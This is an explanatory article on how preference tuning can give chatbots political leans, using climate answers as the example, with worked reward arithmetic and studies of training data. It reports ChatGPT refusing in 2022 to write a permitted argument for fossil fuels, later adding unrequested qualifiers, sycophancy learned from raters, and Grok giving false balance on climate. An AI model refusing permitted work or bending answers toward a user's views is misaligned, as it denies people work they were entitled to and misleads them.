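# Political and ideological bias in chatbots from preference tuning, with climate answers as the example

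## How preference tuning can give a chatbot a political stance

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are language models that companies have trained to answer questions, write on request and decline some requests. In much of this training, paid workers, the developer's own staff or other language models judge which of several answers is better, and the chatbot becomes more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. These judgements are mostly about quality when the request is for a recipe or a fix to a computer program. But if the question is whether a country should burn more coal and gas, choosing the better answer can also be a political judgement, and the trained model may favour one side.

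Many people now ask chatbots such questions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites company figures of more than 900 million monthly users each for OpenAI and Google. It also cites experiments in which conversations with a chatbot changed people's policy attitudes and candidate preferences.

A *stance* is the position expressed in an answer to a question. A *political lean* is a measured tilt of a model's stances toward one political side. *Political bias* is a lean that a stated standard of neutrality or accuracy does not justify. A model can therefore lean without being biased. For example, a model that attributes recent warming to greenhouse gas emissions will agree with Democrats more often than with Republicans in the United States. A questionnaire that includes this point will register a lean, even though the model's answer is correct.

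### From text prediction to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large collection of text. The result is a *base model*. It contains a great deal of knowledge and can imitate many kinds of writer, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Timoneda notes that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with the same question about Germany. A base model given the first lines of an editorial against carbon taxes will probably write the rest.

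The next step is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers train the base model on example prompts paired with good answers so that it learns to answer prompts. This takes very few examples. Timoneda cites work that used about 13,000 pairs and other work that used 1,000. The model then also answers prompts on subjects the examples didn't cover. Presumably the way the examples handle politics carries over too, so a few hundred cautious or opinionated answers could affect how the model responds on many other topics.

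*Preference tuning* is the stage of training in which a chatbot learns from judgements of which answers are better. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the chatbot's weights so that its answers scored higher. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

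*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a shorter method, known as DPO, that needs no separate reward model. It takes pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and directly raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The corrections are largest where the model currently has the order most wrong. Rafailov and colleagues explain that some such selection is necessary because a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it in half its answers. Somebody has to choose which parts of what the model has absorbed will become its behaviour.

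Other language models now do much of the work of choosing which responses are preferred. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of a course on these methods, says that AI feedback became the default after early doubts, and puts its cost at under a cent per prompt, against $1 to $10 or more for a human preference. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate about $1.30 for a human-labelled example and between one and two cents for a synthetic one, including generation. A few hundred dollars of synthetic data was enough for them to train a model to high win rates. Human data for general helpfulness needed a budget roughly a hundred times larger to match those results, and for one of their three models it never did.

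We know less about whether an AI judge chooses as people would. Banerjee and colleagues had two of their own team label 50 helpfulness comparisons. The two agreed with each other on 80% of them, and the judge model that scored the experiments agreed with one on 72% and the other on 76%. These rates are close, but the sample is small and tests ordinary helpfulness, so it is weak evidence of how a judge model would rank two answers on gas drilling. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human labels have more noise and less bias than AI labels. People's idiosyncrasies partly cancel out, whereas one judge model's leaning would recur across the whole dataset. Human judgement is still part of the process, and Lambert adds that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive asset.

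After training, the developer can add a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It may tell the model to avoid opinions on elections or to present several views. The developer can change these instructions overnight without changing the model. Some products also have classifiers that block certain requests before they reach the model and filters that alter answers before the user sees them. Timoneda observes that because developers disclose only part of this process, outsiders usually cannot tell which step produced a given answer.

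### The arithmetic of a majority

Most reward models rest on an assumption about choice known as the Bradley–Terry model. Every answer has a score, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

P is the probability that a randomly drawn rater picks A, and r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The logistic function σ turns any number t into a probability, and exp(t) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power t. If the two rewards are equal, P is 50%, and if r(A) is higher by 2, P is about 88%. Fitting a reward model means finding rewards whose predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

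Tuning then pushes the chatbot toward high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. Without the penalty, training could wreck the model's fluency in pursuit of reward. Rafailov and colleagues derive the best compromise between the two aims:

tuned(y) ∝ base(y) × exp(β × r(y))

Here y is one possible answer to a prompt, base(y) is the probability of that answer before preference tuning, and tuned(y) is its probability afterwards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the tuned probabilities come from calculating the right-hand side for every possible answer and rescaling the results to add up to 1. β (beta) sets how strongly tuning changes these probabilities, and at zero they stay the same. In practice, "base" usually means the model after supervised fine-tuning, so it already includes any stance learned from the example answers.

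Suppose a prompt asks whether a government should phase out fossil fuels faster. Answer A says yes, answer B says no, and 60% of raters prefer A. The reward gap that reproduces this split is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.405. Dividing tuned(A) by tuned(B) shows that the tuned odds of A over B equal the starting odds multiplied by 1.5 to the power β. If the starting model is split 50/50 and β is 1, the odds become 1.5 to 1, and the tuned model gives answer A 60% of the time, matching the raters. If β is 5, the odds become about 7.6 to 1, and the model gives answer A 88% of the time, even though only 60% of raters preferred it.

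The starting split matters as well, as the same calculation shows for three different starting models, all tuned on raters who prefer A by 60 to 40:

| Share of A before tuning | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 70% | 78% | 95% | 99% |

A model that starts out against the raters' majority view stays against it after gentle tuning, but hard tuning moves the model to the majority's view from any of these starting points.

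A β of 10 in the table is an ordinary value. It corresponds to the default of 0.1 used by Rafailov and colleagues, who define β as the strength of the penalty, the inverse of its meaning here. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) calculate that at this setting any preference above 70% turns into a probability above 99%. They use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear. With no penalty, a 51% majority would be enough to cause it.

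These figures describe an ideal end point, and real training may stop well short of it. Developers often halt training early, which Xiao and colleagues accept as a partial remedy. Reward models also misjudge gaps, typically by fitting their training comparisons too closely, and Xiao and colleagues concede that β may then correct the scale of the rewards and have a fairly minor effect of its own. The arithmetic therefore shows that tuning can turn a modest majority into a near-uniform stance, but how far it has done so in a particular chatbot has to be measured.

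Preference tuning can also push a chatbot away from taking a stance. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with ideal data, reward learning ranks answers as a voting method called the Borda rule does, by how often raters prefer each answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Imagine 100 raters and three answers about fossil fuels. Forty raters like the answer for a phase-out best and the answer against it least, thirty-five have the opposite order, and both groups put a balanced answer in the middle. The remaining twenty-five like the balanced answer best, then the answer for a phase-out. The balanced answer wins 62.5% of its comparisons on average, against 52.5% for the answer supporting a phase-out and 35% for the answer opposing it, although only a quarter of the raters put it first. So if the candidates include a decent balanced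 answer, preference tuning may well favour it. Critics of the Borda rule object that it favours bland options in this way.

Developers can undo that moderation by the way they record disagreement. Many take a majority vote for each pair of answers and discard the minority verdicts. Banerjee and colleagues, for instance, drew 32 verdicts per pair from their AI judge and kept only the winner. If a judge model favoured the climate-action answer in 60% of independent verdicts, that answer would win the vote about nine times in ten, leaving ties aside, and the reward gap would grow from 0.405 to about 2.2 before the chatbot's tuning began.

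### Routes by which a stance can enter

In the worked example, the chatbot's stance came from the raters' politics. Preference tuning can also produce a stance in other ways, and more than one can affect the same answer.

- Raters' opinions. Standard methods treat annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth, as Halpern and colleagues point out. If the raters lean one way on energy policy, the reward model will probably lean with them. Outsiders can rarely check, because, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a review of how researchers handle disagreement among annotators, developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022. Nor does a bare choice between two answers record the reason for it, which may have been politics, clarity or length.

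- Written rating guidelines. Somebody has to write down which questions have a right answer and whose views deserve a hearing, and Timoneda describes the rulebooks as full of judgement calls. The same text can steer human and AI judges alike: for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that trained reward models, the language models that labelled pairs worked from nearly the same guideline as the human annotators. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has Claude itself use a published "constitution" to rank possible responses for training.

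- A harm rule that spreads to lawful topics. Raters learn to mark down answers that help people do damage, and the reward model has to extend the pattern to prompts it has never seen. Instructions for a bomb and a speech in favour of coal are very different requests, but both have some connection with harm to people, and a crude generalisation could sweep in the speech. This is one candidate explanation for ChatGPT's refusal in 2022 to argue for more fossil fuels.

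- Rewards for accuracy. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for producing preference data cheaply, an AI judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. Where the evidence on a question favours the position of one political side, a reward for truthfulness will produce a lean toward that side even if nobody involved has any political aim. Such a lean is not bias by a standard of accuracy. It may become bias if the judge also scores a contested policy view as if it were a fact.

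- Rewards for agreeing with the user. Human raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, and models trained on their choices learn *sycophancy*, which means shifting an answer toward what the user seems to believe. The resulting stance varies with the audience. A chatbot could praise a carbon tax to one user and criticise it to the next, and a test that averaged over the two would find no lean.

- Leanings inherited from the base model. One way in is the base(y) term of the formula, which carries the starting model's tilt through tuning. The reward model is another, since developers usually build it from a pretrained language model too. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama on identical preference data with identical settings. The Llama versions gave relatively more reward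 to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. More preference data narrowed the gap, which took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate. These are values in a broad psychological sense and not party politics, but the finding makes it unsafe to blame every lean in a reward model on its raters.

The starting model usually also writes the answers that raters compare. Halpern and colleagues warn that reward learning is sensitive to near-duplicates, so the scores can shift just because one position appears in a dozen paraphrases and its rival only once. A political lean in the answers may therefore affect the tuned model even when the raters have no lean themselves.

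### Four kinds of climate request

Climate change is a useful test case because evidence can settle some requests about it far more fully than others. Timoneda classes it as a settled topic, grouping it with Nazism rather than abortion. That classification suits questions about the cause of warming but applies poorly to questions about carbon taxes.

Human emissions of greenhouse gases are the main cause of the warming since the nineteenth century. If a user asks what causes warming and the chatbot gives natural causes equal standing, it commits *false balance*, because it presents two sides as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. A firm answer that emissions are the main cause is correct, and the reward for accuracy should produce it.

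Other users ask how serious climate change is. Part of the answer is empirical, such as how much temperatures or sea levels are likely to rise under a given path of emissions, and comes with ranges of uncertainty. Another part depends on how much weight someone gives to unlikely disasters, people in poorer countries or people not yet born. Two answers can report the same projections but call them an emergency or a manageable problem, and a rater may prefer one answer because of that wording.

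In a third kind of request, the user asks what to do, such as whether to tax carbon, approve a gas field, subsidise nuclear power or ban new petrol cars. Researchers can estimate what each measure would cost and how far it would cut emissions, but they can't determine from research alone how to weigh those cuts against energy bills, jobs or reliable supply. People who accept every finding of climate science still disagree about that. The 60/40 example applies to these requests, as does the worry that a chatbot will express only the view held by a majority of raters.

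Finally, a user may ask for one side of the argument, such as a debate speech or a letter to a newspaper in favour of more drilling, without asking for the model's own position. The test here is *even-handedness*, which means helping opposing sides equally well and equally willingly when they make matching requests. A chatbot could answer every question about causes correctly and take no view on policy, yet still fail this test by writing a fluent case for wind power and a grudging one for gas.

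Preference tuning has no built-in way to separate factual questions from requests for persuasive writing. The reward model gives each answer a single score and learns from examples which features raise it. If a rater rejects one answer for a false claim about the cause of warming, and rejects a competent speech in favour of gas drilling because of its position, the dataset records both rejections the same way.

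## The fossil-fuel refusal of 2022 and Grok's climate answers of 2025

Two widely reported cases show chatbots leaning in opposite directions on climate. In December 2022, ChatGPT refused to write an argument for using more fossil fuels. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answered a question about the urgency of climate change by presenting the findings of scientific agencies alongside the claims of people who downplay them. Both cases are based on a few conversations that individuals and reporters published.

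### Epstein's request

Alex Epstein, who wrote *The Moral Case for Fossil Fuels*, argues that "human flourishing" should guide energy policy. About three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he asked it for a "10 paragraph argument for using more fossil fuels to increase human happiness." According to The Post Millennial's *Elon Musk warns there's great danger in training AI to lie*, ChatGPT answered that promoting fossil fuels went against its programming. It added that fossil fuels damage the environment and contribute to climate change, which could seriously harm human health and well-being.

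Epstein asked ChatGPT for a one-sided piece of writing, such as a debater or speechwriter might produce, rather than for its own view, so the refusal bears on whether ChatGPT is even-handed.

He posted the exchange on Twitter around 23 December. He wrote that ChatGPT now expressly prohibited arguments for fossil fuels, although it used to offer them, and that it had even left nuclear power out of the alternatives it suggested. He asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, why the company had this policy. *ChatGPT and Fossil Fuels*, a pair of posts on the group blog Chicago Boyz, records Altman's reply that the behaviour was "unintended" and that getting all of this right would take time and more research. Altman added that OpenAI wanted people to get the behaviour they asked for, within very wide bounds.

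As evidence that ChatGPT had changed, Epstein offered screenshots from some weeks earlier in which it had argued for fossil fuels. The older answer began with the plainest falsehood in the affair, the claim that there was a lack of concrete evidence that people are the main cause of climate change, and offered solar radiation and volcanoes as other possible causes. It also called the likely consequences greatly exaggerated and renewable energy expensive and unreliable. Musk responded to the refusal by warning about the danger of training an AI to lie.

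A rater who cared about accuracy would have had good reason to mark that answer down. If enough arguments for fossil fuels got low ratings because they contained false claims about the cause of warming, the reward model may have learned to penalise any argument for fossil fuels, including honest ones about cheap or reliable energy. A reasonable correction for accuracy could then have led to a refusal that nobody wanted. This is a guess that only OpenAI's rating data could confirm.

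### What happened when others asked

Several people repeated the request. One was the Chicago Boyz blogger, who used Epstein's exact words. Fox News put essentially the same question to ChatGPT twice, and Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* describes a further check of Epstein's prompt. The results, in rough order, were:

| When | Who asked | What ChatGPT did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Fox News | Explained ten benefits of fossil fuels and mentioned air pollution and carbon emissions |
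| About 23 December | Epstein | Refused |
| A couple of days later | Chicago Boyz | Wrote what the blogger called "a pretty decent essay" (the blogger did not save the text) |
| After 31 December | Chicago Boyz | Refused, then described the benefits of wind, solar and hydropower |
| Early 2023 | Fox News | Refused and recommended renewable energy |
| Early 2023 | Fox Business | Refused and offered to argue for renewable energy |

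Fox News concluded, as Epstein had, that ChatGPT had changed its response. This may be right, but two conversations can't establish it. A chatbot normally picks each token partly at random, so an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose ChatGPT had refused half the time throughout the winter. Anyone who asked twice would have had a one-in-four chance of getting the argument first and a refusal second, and could easily have taken this for a new ban. Both Fox News and the Chicago Boyz blogger got that sequence. The last three results in the table are all refusals, which would happen one time in eight under the same assumption, so the table only slightly supports a real change.

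The refusal rate is even harder to determine, because people publish the answers that surprise or annoy them. The Post Millennial mentions more than a million sign-ups in ChatGPT's first five days. If 10,000 of those users had asked for such an argument and ChatGPT had refused one in a hundred, people would have had about 100 refusals to post. Several independent reports make it very likely that the refusal was real and not a doctored screenshot, but they fit either a rare fault or a near-total ban.

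Wording also mattered, since ChatGPT clearly could supply the material for the essay when asked differently. One Twitter user told Epstein that ChatGPT had given an ordinary answer about affordability, access and energy security when asked for the case for *continuing* to use fossil fuels. After the refusal, the Chicago Boyz blogger accepted that ChatGPT could not make the argument and asked what the best argument would be if somebody else made it. ChatGPT then listed ten points, including reliability, energy density, jobs and energy independence. The eighth, that finite resources and environmental rules limit the use of fossil fuels, is hardly an argument for them, and a closing note recommended more sustainable energy.

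The Fox Business exchange is the most direct sign of uneven treatment, because ChatGPT offered to make the opposing case in the same reply in which it refused to make Epstein's. None of these early reports included a proper test, which would have meant sending matching requests for and against fossil fuels many times and comparing both the refusals and the quality of the writing.

### OpenAI's written rule

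On 16 February 2023, OpenAI published the post *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* in response to users who had found ChatGPT politically biased or otherwise objectionable. OpenAI accepted that many of their concerns were valid. Alongside the post, it released *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, part of the instructions it gave to the people who rated ChatGPT's answers.

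The Verge's *As conservatives criticize 'woke AI,' here are ChatGPT's rules* reproduces OpenAI's rules on "culture war" topics. ChatGPT was generally supposed to comply when a user asked for an argument for some position, unless the request was inflammatory or dangerous. OpenAI limited that exception to requests that promoted ideas, actions or crimes that had led to massive loss of life, such as genocide, slavery and terrorist attacks. In those cases, ChatGPT could still describe the arguments of historical people and movements, but it could not argue for such things in its own voice. OpenAI's example of a permitted request was "an argument for using more fossil fuels", which ChatGPT was supposed to provide "without qualifiers". The refusal was a mistake by this standard, as Altman had already said.

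It is less clear that the rule came before the mistake. The document is dated July 2022, but *'I can't answer that'* (Kopytoff, 2023) reports that OpenAI updated the guidelines in December, after the launch. The example and Epstein's prompt both contain the phrase "argument for using more fossil fuels". If OpenAI wrote the example in July, ChatGPT broke an existing rule and the resemblance is a coincidence. If OpenAI added it in late December, it may have been a response to Epstein, and the raters behind the December model would not have seen it.

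ChatGPT still did not follow the rule in February. Boucher (2023), in *Response to OpenAI's How AI systems should behave, who gets to decide*, tried the example the day after OpenAI published it. ChatGPT argued for fossil fuels, but it began by disclaiming any position on a controversial issue and ended with a warning about pollution, climate change and health. Boucher considered these qualifiers. Some readers would find the warning useful, and it was a milder fault than a refusal, but OpenAI had told its raters that such an answer should have no qualifiers.

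### From a rule to a behaviour

ChatGPT did not look up these guidelines before answering, so a sentence in them about fossil fuels could affect it only through the answers that reviewers had scored with that sentence in mind. OpenAI said the process was more like training a dog than ordinary programming. Because nobody can foresee every request, OpenAI gave its reviewers a few broad categories and relied on the model to generalise from their ratings. If the reviewers saw hundreds of requests for harmful material and only a handful of one-sided essays on energy, the model could easily have learned the wrong boundary.

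Raters could also disagree in good faith about what the guidelines allowed. According to The Verge, the guidelines' list of inappropriate content included "content attempting to influence the political process". One rater might see a ten-paragraph case for burning more coal and gas as a permitted essay, and another as forbidden political persuasion. The fossil-fuel example settled that case for raters who remembered it, but it didn't cover requests to argue against a carbon tax or for a new pipeline.

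Commentators also proposed other causes. A few days before Epstein's post, UnHerd (2022) quoted the researcher David Rozado as saying that ChatGPT's left-wing lean most likely came from its training text, which he expected to over-represent establishment sources. UnHerd's writer thought this might explain some of the bias, but also blamed explicit policies at OpenAI. Rozado's explanation accounts for a general lean better than for this refusal. A base model does not ordinarily decline requests, and internet text contains plenty of arguments for fossil fuels, so some later step probably taught ChatGPT to refuse, even if the training text supplied the reasons it gave.

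The Chicago Boyz blogger took the phrase "goes against my programming" as a sign that people at OpenAI had made the change deliberately. But ChatGPT generated that phrase as part of its answer, and a chatbot's statements about its own training are unreliable. Other refusals of the same prompt gave different reasons, including scientific consensus and global efforts to limit climate change, which is evidence against a fixed message from a filter. The reworded request also succeeded, and a filter that blocked the whole topic would presumably have blocked the ten points too. The refusals look most like behavior the model learned in supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning, though outsiders could not rule out an instruction in the system prompt.

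OpenAI's post supports the idea of a training error in general terms, but it does not identify the cause of the fossil-fuel refusal. The company wrote that fine-tuning sometimes "falls short of our intent", that ChatGPT refused some things it should answer and answered some it should refuse, and that any political biases were "bugs, not features". It promised to give raters clearer instructions about bias and said it was working to share aggregate demographic information about them, since their backgrounds were another possible source of bias. The general problem persisted. In October 2025, the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, still acknowledged that the models in its products did not fully follow it.

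### Grok on whether climate change is urgent

In May 2025 Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, asked Grok whether climate change is an urgent threat to the planet. According to Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, reprinted from E&E News, Grok cited risks identified by NASA and NOAA, the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, then contrasted these findings with claims from people who play the risks down. Dessler had tested chatbots for years. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini gave the mainstream scientific view, and earlier versions of Grok had not promoted fringe views in this way. He described many of the new arguments as worn-out denier talking points that did not deserve another hearing.

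An E&E News reporter then asked Grok the question three times over several days. In the first answer, Grok called climate change a serious threat "with urgent aspects" and said its immediacy depends on perspective, geography and timeframe. In the second, it complained of extreme rhetoric on both sides. In the third, it wrote that the planet would endure and that the most immediate risks were to farming, infrastructure, economies and vulnerable species. E&E News thought many scientists would accept that point. ChatGPT and Gemini both began their answers with "yes."

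A mixed answer to this question is not necessarily false balance, because calling climate change urgent is partly a value judgement. Grok mentioned the argument of Bjørn Lomborg, a prominent critic of climate policy, that adapting is cheaper than drastic cuts in emissions. This contested policy claim may well belong in an answer about what to do. But Grok used it to answer a question about danger, where it can give readers the impression that scientists disagree about the risks themselves. ChatGPT's reply also went beyond the question by stating that urgent action to cut emissions was required, which is a recommendation, though one many people agree with.

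Critics of mainstream climate policy object to this step from evidence to recommendation. *AI models and their "knowledge" of climate change* (2026), a post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's website, criticises an AI model's answer for treating consensus as proof and mixing precautionary policy with settled fact. It also faults the answer for not separating confident observations, such as rising carbon dioxide, from less certain projections of temperatures in 2100. Someone who holds this view would consider an answer like Grok's an improvement because it shows that the policy conclusion is open to dispute. The objection has some force against ChatGPT's "urgent action", but it gives no reason to reopen the question of what causes the warming.

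Prominent conservatives had complained that Grok was too liberal, and Musk had agreed and promised to rid it of liberal ideas. But xAI did not answer E&E News's questions about the climate responses. The article instead quotes Grok, which wrote that xAI had taken steps to make it "politically neutral" and that this could amplify minority views such as climate scepticism. E&E News treated this as an acknowledgement of the change, but it is no better evidence than ChatGPT's remark about its programming, since Grok could have assembled the explanation from news coverage of Musk's complaints. Dessler wrote in his newsletter that he thought xAI had specifically programmed Grok to give both sides. Branch quotes this view in *What We're Up Against* and rightly calls it speculation.

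The only estimate of frequency in the Grok reports comes from Théo Alves Da Costa, an AI engineer who heads the French nonprofit Data for Good. He told E&E News that Grok made misleading climate claims about 10% of the time and that no other major model did so. The figure is hard to use because the article gives neither the number of questions nor his definition of misleading, but it suggests that most of Grok's climate answers were sound even then. Hausfather (2025), another climate scientist, formed a similar impression in *Consensus machines* from watching people consult Grok on X, Musk's social network. He found it surprisingly consistent in giving accurate answers on climate change, vaccines and evolution, often to users who had hoped for different answers.

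These observations are easier to reconcile with Dessler's if Grok treats the cause of warming differently from its seriousness. Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 and that Grok largely writes, follows such a pattern. Waldman (2025), in *Musk version of Wikipedia takes different tack on climate*, found that it accepts fossil fuels as the root cause but gives space to contrarian views. Hausfather may also have been watching a newer version of Grok in November than the one Dessler tested.

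None of this shows which step produced Grok's answers of May 2025. Preference tuning could have taught Grok to favour replies that present two sides. Grok also draws on posts from X, where climate denial is common, so it may have retrieved the sceptical arguments while answering. Cues from the user can also affect its answers. In a later test recorded in the AI Incident Database, Grok recommended different climate commentators to a conventional user and a conspiratorial one. Musk had blamed the internet's "woke content" for the liberal lean he wanted to remove, which would mean that the lean came from pretraining.

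The system prompt is another possible cause. Hausfather recalls that xAI used it in 2025 to tell Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well, and that Grok was soon calling itself "MechaHitler" and making insinuations about Jewish people. That happened in July, too late to explain Dessler's results, but an earlier instruction could have had a milder effect on climate answers. To identify the cause, someone would have to ask the same model the same questions many times, with and without its system prompt and its access to X, and then ask a copy from before preference tuning.

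## Political content in training data, and models before and after tuning

Outsiders can't test the versions of most commercial chatbots that existed before preference tuning, because the companies keep them private. But some developers publish their base models, and a few also publish the training data. If a base model already leans politically, preference tuning did not create that lean, although it may have strengthened, hidden or reversed it.

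### Survey answers from base and tuned models

An early comparison comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long since replaced, and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter rather than collecting written answers. A model that gave "A" a probability of 70% was treated like a population in which 70% of people chose A.

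They scored how well a model matches a group as follows:

match = average over all questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

N is the number of options. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement that would turn the model's spread of answers into the group's, where moving everybody one step along the scale costs 1. A match of 1 means identical spreads, and 0 means that the model and the group are at opposite ends of every question. For people who describe themselves as conservative or liberal, the scores were:

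| Model | Type | Conservatives | Liberals | Liberal minus conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| j1-grande | Base | 0.800 | 0.786 | −0.014 |
| j1-jumbo | Base | 0.796 | 0.792 | −0.004 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | Tuned | 0.780 | 0.788 | +0.008 |
| ada | Base | 0.810 | 0.798 | −0.012 |
| davinci | Base | 0.773 | 0.774 | +0.001 |
| text-ada-001 | Tuned | 0.707 | 0.696 | −0.011 |
| text-davinci-001 | Tuned | 0.707 | 0.715 | +0.008 |
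| text-davinci-002 | Tuned | 0.748 | 0.767 | +0.019 |
| text-davinci-003 | Tuned | 0.683 | 0.721 | +0.038 |

The base models are about equally close to liberals and conservatives, or slightly closer to conservatives. Four of the five tuned models, all except text-ada-001, are closer to liberals. Santurkar and colleagues also found a shift toward the views of educated and wealthy people.

The differences are small, and the model moved left while agreeing less with both liberals and conservatives. Between davinci and text-davinci-003, the match with liberals fell by 0.053 and the match with conservatives fell by 0.090. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose liberals split 40/30/20/10 across four options and conservatives split 10/20/30/40. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.83 with both groups. A model that always picks the first option scores 0.67 with liberals and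 0.33 with conservatives, so becoming decisive lowers agreement with both groups, but more with conservatives. In the real data, text-davinci-003 was extremely decisive, giving Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

This makes the base models' apparent neutrality hard to interpret. If their answers were spread almost evenly, a faint lean would barely affect the score. Tuning might have created text-davinci-003's lean, or it might have strengthened a slight lean that was already there.

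The comparison also can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because Santurkar and colleagues grouped supervised and reinforcement learning together under "human feedback". They relied on information published by the companies to identify base models, and they warn that j1-grande, for example, may already have had some instruction training. The lean wasn't uniform either, since text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 gave conservative answers on religion.

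### Political text in the training sets

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for political lean in the text that models learn from. They mainly studied OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data for each stage of training. The first analysis covered OLMo 2, and a 2026 revision added OLMo 3. They also examined the pretraining data of two other open models, Falcon and Pythia.

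They drew large random samples of documents and had a language model label each one left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the revised analysis, the pretraining sets contain between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The ratio is 6.28 in OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning set and 4.46 in its DPO set.

Most of the data is not political. Documents with a left or right lean make up 5.4% of the pretraining data and 2.46% of the data from the later stages. The pretraining sets are much larger, so they contain far more political text in total. This doesn't necessarily give pretraining more influence, because a model can learn how to behave as an assistant from a few thousand examples.

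In the OLMo 2 pretraining data, much of the left-leaning text came from established outlets, especially The Guardian and HuffPost, while blogs supplied a larger share of the right-leaning text. Left-leaning documents about climate stressed urgency, scientific authority and large-scale change. Right-leaning ones stressed economic stability, sovereignty and scepticism of rapid regulation, and often presented technology or deregulation as the practical solution. The training data therefore includes both positions, but in unequal amounts.

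The documents in the supervised set are mostly conversations between a user and an assistant. Ceron and colleagues sorted the political ones by topic, and one of the larger topics has "harmful", "stereotypes", "respect" and "request" among its most typical words. The documents in that topic look like answers in which an assistant declines or softens an offensive request. If so, part of the set's left lean may come from examples that developers wrote to make the model polite or safe, without political intent. Another topic, on global warming and carbon emissions, was among the twenty largest for left-leaning documents but not for right-leaning ones. Some of those documents may simply explain mainstream climate science in language that a classifier labels left-leaning.

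### How far to trust the labels

The OLMo 2 analysis used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as its classifier. Ceron and colleagues tested it on 4,434 news articles that people had already rated, and it agreed with those ratings on 75% of them. It labelled 14.1% of the neutral articles left-leaning and 5.5% right-leaning. Mistakes on neutral text alone would therefore produce about 2.6 left-leaning labels for every right-leaning one, which is close to the ratios of 2.3 to 3.1 that the analysis found in the pretraining sets. Because well over nine in ten documents are neutral, these mistakes could seriously distort the measured ratios.

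However, among 171 training documents that people had judged to be left- or right-leaning, the classifier correctly identified 80% of the left-leaning ones and 86% of the right-leaning ones. This difference in accuracy makes the data look less left-leaning than it is. Ceron and colleagues also counted web pages from left- and right-leaning news outlets, without using the classifier. Left-leaning outlets accounted for 59% to 65% of these pages, even after a correction for the larger number of such outlets in the list. The pretraining data therefore probably does lean left, but perhaps less than the document counts suggest. Errors on neutral news articles alone would not produce a ratio as high as the 6.28 in the supervised set.

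### Do the models take the same sides as the data?

The next step was to compare the models' stances with those in the documents. Ceron and colleagues took 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare on at least three days a week. They put each statement to the models in six wordings, with 12 sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers to every combination. That makes 2,160 answers per statement. A model's response to a statement is:

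r = (A − D) / (A + D)

A is the number of times the model agrees and D the number of times it disagrees, so r runs from −1 to 1. The statements belong to eight policy issues: environmental protection, social welfare, a liberal society, liberal economic policy, open foreign policy, law and order, restrictive financial policy and restrictive migration policy. The stance on an issue is an average of the responses in which firm answers carry more weight:

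stance = Σ |r| × (a × r) / Σ |r|

Here a is 1 if agreeing with the statement means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it, and Σ is the sum over all statements on that issue. If a model scores 0.9 on one supportive statement and −0.1 on another, the plain average is 0.4 but the weighted stance is 0.8. The method stops a base model's erratic answers from outweighing its consistent ones, but it also makes the remaining stances look stronger.

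A language model judged whether each document supported or opposed each policy. A training set's stance on each policy is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum. Across the eight issues, the stances of models and their training data had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. The correlation for Pythia was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

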